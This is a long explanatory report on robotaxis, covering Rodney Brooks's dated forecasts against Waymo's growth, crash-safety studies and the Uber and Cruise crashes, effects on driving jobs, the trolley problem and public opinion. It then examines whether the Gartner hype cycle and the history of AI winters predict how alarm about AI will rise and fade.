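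Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and would now send the cars information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature because the company lacks the staff to support it. His worry is reasonable, because people had confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings and the total therefore doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone. But if the cars keep requesting confirmation as often, the next large power cut will cause the same jam unless Waymo keeps far more people on duty than it normally needs.

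He also asks what would happen in an earthquake. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for tasks such as closing a door a passenger has left open, and it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. After an earthquake, the gig workers might have no phone signal and the firefighters would have more urgent things to do.

### How good were the sceptic's forecasts?

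On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated forecasts, and he has scored them every January since. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Forecast for the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo offers more than this in several cities |
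| A wider service in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo reached ten markets in February 2026, with cars that serve only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is far short of this |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Waymo has something close to this, with remote assistance |
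| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has done so |

His 2020 scorecard gives 2022 for the first forecast, while his 2026 scorecards give 2021, although he says he has never changed the original text. The difference doesn't affect his own marking, because he doesn't accept that such a service existed even in 2023.

A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the thing arrives early, so a list of them will look very good when an entire industry runs late. Brooks's forecast for 2032 is the one most likely to have failed. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He added a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself wrong. It covers cases where something appears to have happened but differs from what people had promised. In August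 2026, his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gave Waymo as the first example, because people still intervene while its cars are driving.

Brooks can make a decent case for this. When critics dismissed the Turing test, it helped to ask whether they had objected before or after a machine passed. Brooks set out his definition in January 2019, before any such service existed, writing that driverless meant having no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". The companies had also promised cars that drove themselves, and they expected to profit by no longer paying people to drive. His objection about pick-up points is not quite arbitrary, since he took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him right at his house.

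But SAE's standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, such as answering a car's request for help, and a car that receives only assistance can still be at level 4. Brooks says level 4 means more than this, which matches how executives talked about it but not the written definition.

Waymo's cars sometimes need help from remote staff. Brooks writes that this is "believed to be every few miles", but gives no source. Hubbard reports California's figures for July to September 2026, which include 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a Waymo, or one every 206 miles. Brooks could still be right, because the figure covers only stops and a car may get help without stopping. But the stops require little labour. If each took five minutes of staff time, they would take about 13,500 hours in the quarter, whereas driving the quarter's 33.3 million miles at 15 miles an hour would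 take 2.2 million hours. The remote staff are not secretly doing the drivers' work, although a full account of the costs would have to include the cleaners, chargers and gig workers.

Brooks has also weakened his own case. In August 2026 he decided to count services with remote assistance when scoring his forecast about 50 cities, since "the world has changed out from under me". That decision doesn't affect the result, because Waymo will not reach 50 cities in time under either definition. But if he applied the same definition to the forecast for 2032, he would have to mark it as too pessimistic, apart from his complaint about pick-up points. That seems the fairer verdict, because a passenger in San Francisco can summon a car with nobody in it and ride across the city, which is most of what the forecast said would not happen before 2032.

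Some of his more recent judgements have also been too gloomy. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years from any realistic deployment of a robotaxi without a steering wheel. In November Tesla launched such a vehicle, the Cybercab, in Austin, and the Los Angeles Times reports that federal regulators opened an investigation a day later. A launch can be very small, so he may still be right about realistic deployment.

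Brooks's forecasts were much better than the executives'. His 2018 predictions implied no more than ten cities by now, which was roughly right. Lyft's forecast implied that most of its drivers would be gone by 2021.

### What is on the road in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* puts the figure at 250,000 in April 2025. Weekly ridership therefore grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven, so growth was still fast but had slowed markedly.

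Waymo is still making forecasts. In February 2026 its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described how it would reach a million trips a week that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In early December UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still gave the weekly total as more than 500,000. California accounts for much of Waymo's business, and rides there reached about 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above the April peak. Unless growth elsewhere has been very rapid, Waymo will probably not reach a million trips a week this year.

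In November Waymo said it operates in 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though some news reports give the number as 14 or 15. The recalls that month covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had about 1,500 in May 2025.

Between July and September, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that some cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that the freeway pause had left the cars badly spread out. Waymo earns nothing from empty miles, but the cars need remote help at about the same rate per mile with or without a passenger.

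Waymo's American competitors are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, but passengers had to apply to the company first. Tesla has mostly kept an employee in the front seat in Austin. In October 2025 Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, but in November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would have meant about 60 cars. Motional is also expanding. Cruise, which had the first regular service in the centre of a major American city, no longer exists.

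China has a driverless taxi industry of comparable size. Its best-known service, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported passing 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached about six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

### Neither soon everywhere nor never

The forecast that self-driving cars would soon be everywhere has failed. Half a million rides a week is about one for every 700 Americans, and the cars operate in only a few areas, currently without using freeways. Until recently Waymo also avoided places with heavy snow. It opened to the public in Denver only in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so winter there will be a new test. In 2012 many people imagined a car that a family could own and send anywhere. That car would have to be at level 5, and as of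 January 2026 no company claimed to have built one.

The opposite forecast became popular once the predicted dates had passed. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek ran a headline saying that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion in spending. Ford gave up on Argo AI the same month because it thought profitable, fully autonomous cars were still a long way off. Ford may yet be right about profit, but less than two years later Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and less than two years after that it was giving 500,000.

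Optimists saw cars learn to handle common situations and assumed that rare ones would take about as long. Many pessimists then treated the missed dates as evidence that the cars would never work, although a missed date shows only that the forecaster got the timing wrong. By 2020, some of the richest companies in the world had been breaking promises about self-driving cars for eight years, but that October Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

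## Self-driving cars: the fears about deaths, jobs and moral choices

A self-driving car killed someone more than two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. People feared that such cars would kill many more as they spread, put millions of drivers out of work, and have to be programmed to choose between victims. There is now good evidence about crashes, but much less about jobs, because a few thousand robotaxis can't have much effect on a national labour market. Situations that require a choice between victims have hardly come up.

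### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit her at about 39 miles an hour and killed her. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. That was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact,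 but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, because the cars had been braking for hazards that weren't there. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly and supervising its test drivers poorly. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB also faulted Arizona, which had welcomed the tests, for insufficient oversight, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

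Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh at the end of 2018 and handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, two years later.

People who had warned that companies were testing unready cars on public roads were right about Uber's car. It was dangerous because it was weak and Uber put it on a public road anyway. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that early fears came to little because early machines were weak.

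### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her before stopping. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side. The car was programmed to pull over after such a collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

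A human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise might have survived the second if the only problem had been a terrible software fault. But its staff did not mention the dragging when they met California's regulators the next day. Cruise said it had played them the full video, while the regulators said they had seen only the part up to the first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that internet trouble may have interrupted the video, and that the staff knew about the dragging but had relied on the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned in November, and in 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

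The regulators had relied on the company to tell them what its car had done, and because its account was misleading, they nearly missed the most important fact.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. Neither program recovered, but this explanation is a little too simple, since Uber carried on for more than two years and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for stopping.

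Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, thinks people make too much of single crashes. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that self-driving cars should be judged on data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video". He is right that such data is the way to measure how often the cars crash, but a single crash can reveal a fault that a crash rate would not. Investigators learned from one crash that Uber's software did not account for people crossing a road where they often do.

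### Comparing robotaxis with people

A simple count of crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, and one report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. More than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo dealt with this by focusing on injuries and adding an estimate of unreported crashes. They published comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles, and the company now updates the figures on its website. The insurer Swiss Re instead measured claims that other people make against the car's insurance. These claims don't depend on police reports, but Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study.

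Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

| Study | Who did it | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
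|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% in injury crashes at junctions |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
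| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injury or death |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the first of these results, and Waymo gives the breakdown for 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the insurance study found nine property damage claims and two injury claims. At the human rate, there would have been about 75 and 25.

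The independent study supports Waymo's main claim, since both find about 80% fewer injury crashes. But their estimates of how often human drivers crash differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they help raise Waymo's advantage there to 90%, compared with about 76% in the IIHS figures.

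In the IIHS study, Waymos in San Francisco had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than people, but that result is based on two crashes. The study also doesn't establish that Waymos are safer for cyclists. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but their true rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to several times higher. Waymo's own figures, which cover five times the distance, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

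The IIHS still relies on Waymo for mileage data and written crash accounts, some of which are heavily redacted. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for anyone to calculate its crash rate, so the good results apply only to Waymo.

IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's driverless cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

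Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. If those 31 crashes had injured people as often as the crashes with passengers did, the reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would shrink from about 75% to about 66%. Jang, who looked at all operators, finds that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, which fires even in an empty car, have fallen just as much.

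Waymo's data don't fully support its claim that at least 841 people "avoided injuries they otherwise would have sustained". The company assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove, but nearly half of its recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. If that share had held throughout, and each passenger would otherwise have gone the same distance in a private car, Waymo would have prevented about 350 injury crashes, which is still a large benefit.

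Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) cites San Francisco's 26 road deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025 as evidence against Waymo. This evidence is weak, because human drivers would have been in about two fatal crashes over all the miles Waymo has ever driven in the Bay Area. Even a perfect robotaxi would have made no visible difference to the city's total.

A good average safety record can also hide a particular danger, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses. School officials in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Separately, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

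### How many miles prove a car safe?

Road deaths are so rare that even a very dangerous fleet could drive for a long time without one. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), that rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

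If cars kill at a rate of r per mile, the chance that they kill nobody in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed 275 million in July. But the calculation behind the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos.

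In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

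Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Waymo was at fault. The deaths still belong in the comparison, because the human rate also includes fatal crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

RAND's rate is also the wrong one for this purpose because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence under each rate.

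| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At least two of the fatal crashes happened before the end of June. By the better measure, Waymo was then about 15 million miles short of the distance it needed, and the Dallas crash increased that distance, as any other fatal crash would. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its record on serious injuries makes it likely that its cars also kill less often than human drivers do, but that is an inference from other kinds of crash.

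Even with enough miles, the results would apply only to the cars that drove them. Waymo keeps changing its software, and Jang points out that each release changes the risk an insurer is covering. Nearly 90% of the miles also come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and very few were driven on freeways or in snow.

### Drivers' jobs

In December 2016 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change between 2.2 and 3.1 million American jobs. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, said that driverless trucks could eliminate up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million driving jobs in the United States and Europe by 2030.

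The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States has so far risen, from about 1.7 million in 2016 to a little over 2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving unit, began running driverless trucks in Texas in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request.

The forecasters may have been right that a driverless truck would replace a driver, but few such trucks had arrived. The Council gave no firm date, so its warning can't yet be called a false alarm. The Forum's forecast has a few years left, but losses on that scale by 2030 now look very unlikely.

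Taxi drivers face a more immediate threat. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 6,000 drivers. The net job loss is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and Waymo employs cleaners, technicians and remote staff. It would be hard to detect in national employment figures, but it could already matter to drivers in San Francisco, where the rides are concentrated.

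Better software makes robotaxis safer, which should ease the fear of crashes, but it also makes them more likely to replace drivers. Waymo's safety record should therefore make drivers more worried about their jobs.

### The trolley problem

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer only onto one of two tracks, one with five workers on it and the other with one. Philosophers use this case, now called the trolley problem, and its variants to ask when it is permissible to kill one person to save several. Self-driving cars seemed to turn it into an engineering problem, because someone would have to decide in advance whether a car whose brakes failed should hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

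Edmond Awad and colleagues put choices like this to the public on a website called the Moral Machine. Their 2018 paper in Nature analysed almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The participants had chosen to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Still, the differences between countries suggested that no single set of rules would please everyone.

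In an earlier study, published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves preferred a car that protected its passengers. A manufacturer that programmed its cars in the way the public approved of might therefore sell fewer of them.

There is little sign that robotaxis face such choices on the road. The puzzle requires a car that can't stop but can still steer, and certainty about who will die on either path. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was standing still and so could not choose whom to hit. In another six it was moving at no more than five miles an hour, and it was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64. In most emergencies braking is the best response for everyone, and a car that detects the danger early enough avoids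 the dilemma.

The cars also have much less information than the puzzle assumes. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, at times labelling her a bicycle, so it could not have compared her age with anyone else's. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features.

Engineers make moral choices about risks spread over many journeys. Uber's one-second delay, for example, reduced needless braking, which can itself cause crashes, but made its cars react later to real hazards. A company must also decide how slowly its cars should pass a row of parked cars where a child might run out, and regulators must decide how safe a fleet should be before it carries passengers. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save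 more lives than waiting for much better ones. That argument depends on the cars being safer from the start, which Uber's were not, and on the public accepting deaths caused by machines if fewer people die overall.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans remain uneasy about riding in driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so, including 43% who would be not at all comfortable. Only 5% said they had ridden in one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* puts the uncomfortable share in Britain at 73%, the highest of the eight countries.

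Among Pew respondents who had ridden in a self-driving car, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may reassure people, but nervous people also avoid riding, and Pew's figures can't separate the two effects. A survey by the research company Cox Automotive provides slightly better evidence because it asked whether people's opinions had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that 83% of those who had ridden in a robotaxi said their opinion had improved, though they had also chosen to ride.

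Cox also found that about one person in five had ridden in a robotaxi, roughly four times Pew's figure. That can't be right for all American adults, because it would mean more than 50 million riders. Waymo reached half a million rides a week only in March 2026, and even at that rate 50 million rides would take about two years, with many going to repeat customers. Cox's sample may have overrepresented city dwellers or people interested in cars, and some respondents may have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla. Pew's figure is more trustworthy because Pew recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, but even 5% would mean about 13 million people and may be somewhat high.

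Researchers at UC San Diego analysed what 4,631 members of Pew's panel expected driverless cars to do to society. The answers appear to date from November 2021, before Waymo's driverless cars were open to the public in San Francisco. About 85% expected the cars to lead to job losses, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. People with more education, income and knowledge of the cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality. Teaching people about the technology may therefore bring companies more passengers without reducing worry about jobs.

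## Whether AI alarm follows a hype cycle

Expectations of self-driving cars rose until about 2017, collapsed as the promised dates passed, and partly recovered once Waymo was carrying paying passengers. People often call this pattern a hype cycle, after a model the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner's model describes hopes for a technology, and fears may not rise and fall with them. If alarm about AI does follow the same curve, the warnings of 2026 may be near their peak and likely to fade.

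### Gartner's five stages

Gartner draws a line that climbs steeply, drops, and then rises gently to a steady level. Its height stands for expectations, and time runs from left to right. Gartner divides the line into five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough or early demonstration attracts the press, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The publicity produces some success stories and many failures. Some companies take up the technology, but many don't.
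3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Trials fail to deliver and interest fades. Some suppliers go out of business, and investors keep paying only if the survivors improve their products.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Companies learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers bring out better versions.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology comes into ordinary use.

Publicity drives the first rise, because hardly anyone has used the technology yet. Failed trials cause the fall, and the recovery comes from experience and better products.

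Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that most of the hype cycle curve comes before widespread adoption. Generative AI, which produces text and pictures, does not fit this pattern well. Gartner (2024) announced in August that it was past the peak, so it should have been in or near the trough by 2025, but chatbots were already in mass use by then.

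Gartner sells its charts as a guide to timing. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes them as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and a way for companies to decide when to act. According to WHYY's *Believe the hype*, a detailed version once cost $7,500, and most buyers were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. A buyer who waited for the trough could avoid earlier adopters' mistakes, but only if the chart placed the trough correctly.

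### Tests of the model

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which included 46 technologies. They compared the charts with the number of news articles and internet searches for tidal power, solar cells and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model to calculate a technology's position.

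In *The hype cycle model*, published six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought hype was real, and suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies spread. Steinert worked on both papers and both rely on Gartner's records, so they shouldn't count as independent tests.

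Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the cycle because they misremember how technologies arrived. The technology critic David Gerard notes that some technologies vanish from later charts. Others first appear halfway along the curve. The smartphone entered in 2006 on the "slope of enlightenment", without having passed through the peak.

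The hype cycle looks more accurate than it is because some technologies disappear from the chart. A technology may leave because it failed, because it became part of something else, or because the analysts lost interest. Anyone who studies only the technologies that stayed will overestimate how often technologies recover.

The Economist's *Free exchange* extended Mullany's work in 2024 and found that only "maybe a fifth" of technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others came into wide use without those swings in mood. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that "vibe-based data" allow few definite conclusions.

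Chance alone may explain why even a fifth of technologies follow the cycle. If we measured interest in a technology at four dates and the values came in random order, interest would rise, fall and rise again in five of the 24 possible orders, or about 21% of the time. The comparison is rough, because The Economist also required widespread adoption.

Hype cycles do seem to occur in some industries. Shi and Herniman describe a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. The model therefore describes a pattern that sometimes occurs, but that is not enough to base a forecast on.

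### A curve without a scale

Gartner's curve is hard to refute because neither axis has a proper scale. Shi and Herniman complain that the vertical axis could mean either expectations or visibility, which can move in opposite directions. When an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the technology became more visible and people presumably expected less of it, so an analyst could cite the week of the crash as evidence of either a peak or a fall.

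The time axis has no fixed length either. Suppose newspapers print 10 articles about a technology in its first year, 100 in the next and 60 in the third, and an analyst says the hype has peaked. If the count then falls to 30, the analyst can say the technology is entering the trough. If it rises to 80, the analyst can say the recovery has come early. If it reaches 200, the analyst can say the earlier 100 was only a step on the way up. All three outcomes fit the curve, so none can show that it is wrong.

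Gartner also moves technologies backwards. In 2023 it placed cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, on the slope of enlightenment. A year later they were at the bottom of the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner explained that many new services built on generative AI had come to market and that customers were having trouble with their reliability and cost. The explanation is sensible, but buyers can't rely on a technology's position on the slope if it may later move back into the trough.

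To make the model testable, its users would have to choose the technologies and the measure in advance. They could predict, for example, that the number of news articles about a technology will fall by at least half within three years of its peak and recover to three-quarters of that peak within ten. Such a forecast could turn out to be wrong, as the carmakers' dated promises did.

### The perceptron and the AI winters

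AI is supposed to fit the curve especially well because it has had several periods when funding and interest dried up. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter by a group that Rodney Brooks chaired, states that hype about AI has followed Gartner's general pattern. It gives no measurements to support this, but the booms and disappointments did happen.

An early boom began with the perceptron, a machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It learned to sort images into two categories by changing its internal connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. According to an essay on the website The Conversation, the New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy said the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes a description of Rosenblatt's own project,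 according to which such devices would eventually translate languages and sort military intelligence.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what a machine with one layer of adjustable connections cannot do. One task beyond it is the "exclusive or", for instance telling whether exactly one of two lamps is on. The machine gives each lamp a weight, w₁ or w₂, adds up the weights of the lamps that are on, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold θ. To get every case right, it needs:

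- both lamps off, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- only one lamp on, answer yes: w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ
- both lamps on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

By the middle line, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. But by the last line, w₁ + w₂ must be at most θ. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so no amount of training would help.

A network with an extra layer can do the task, and the networks behind ChatGPT have many layers. Minsky and Papert had found a limit of one design, but Chauvet calls their book the death blow to Rosenblatt's whole approach. Pessimists about self-driving cars later made a similar mistake.

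The Conversation dates the first AI winter to 1974 and attributes it to the perceived failure of the perceptron. Chauvet instead connects it with a 1973 review of AI research in which the British mathematician James Lighthill questioned the exaggerated claims of the perceptron's rivals, researchers who wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. By Chauvet's account, they controlled almost all the field's research money in the 1970s and early 1980s. The perceptron had lost its standing several years before 1974, so its failure can hardly explain the winter by itself.

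The next boom came with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists to tasks such as diagnosing disease. They failed in situations their rules did not cover, and by 1987 another winter had begun. Brooks's group quotes the historian Thomas Haigh's view that "an exploding bubble of hype triggered the real AI Winter in the late 1980s". By calling this winter "real", Haigh implies that the slump of the 1970s was milder.

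### How promises bring on a winter

Researchers need money before their invention works, when funders have little to measure. Shi and Herniman cite work showing that decisions at this stage depend more on expected than on current performance. A laboratory that promises a translating machine in five years therefore has an advantage over one that promises a modest improvement. When it wins the money, its rivals have a reason to make bolder promises.

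The grants pay for demonstrations, reporters write about them, and other funders join in because they don't want to miss an important technology. After a while, people treat the shared expectation as fact. Each funder takes comfort from the others, though few have checked the evidence themselves.

This shared confidence makes the collapse sudden. When a well-known project misses its date, every funder who relied on the general mood has the same reason to leave. The cuts also end projects that might have worked, which makes the whole field look worse. A fall in the financial markets may also end a boom, even if the technology is doing well.

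Some AI researchers see the first half of this process in their own field. In a survey that Brooks's group reports, 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI's abilities match reality, and 74% agreed that hype drives research directions. But only about a third of survey participants chose to answer these questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so.

### Is there a 30-year cycle?

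Chauvet claims that a cycle of early successes in AI, followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties, has recurred "almost to the clock" every 30 years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Unlike Gartner's curve, this cycle has a stated length, so the facts can contradict it.

The dates are less regular than he suggests. The main critic he names for 1958 is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1965. Dreyfus is also one of the main critics he names for 1988, along with his brother Stuart. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who criticised logic-based AI in 1988, reappears in the third round, so the debate recurs partly because the same people continued it.

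The year 1988 also shows why it is hard to place AI as a whole on a hype curve. Expert systems were in a winter, but neural networks were booming again, and one researcher compared recent Cognitive Science Society meetings to "pep rallies" for neural networks. In a comparison that Brooks's group borrows, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken talk of "AI" to a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines.

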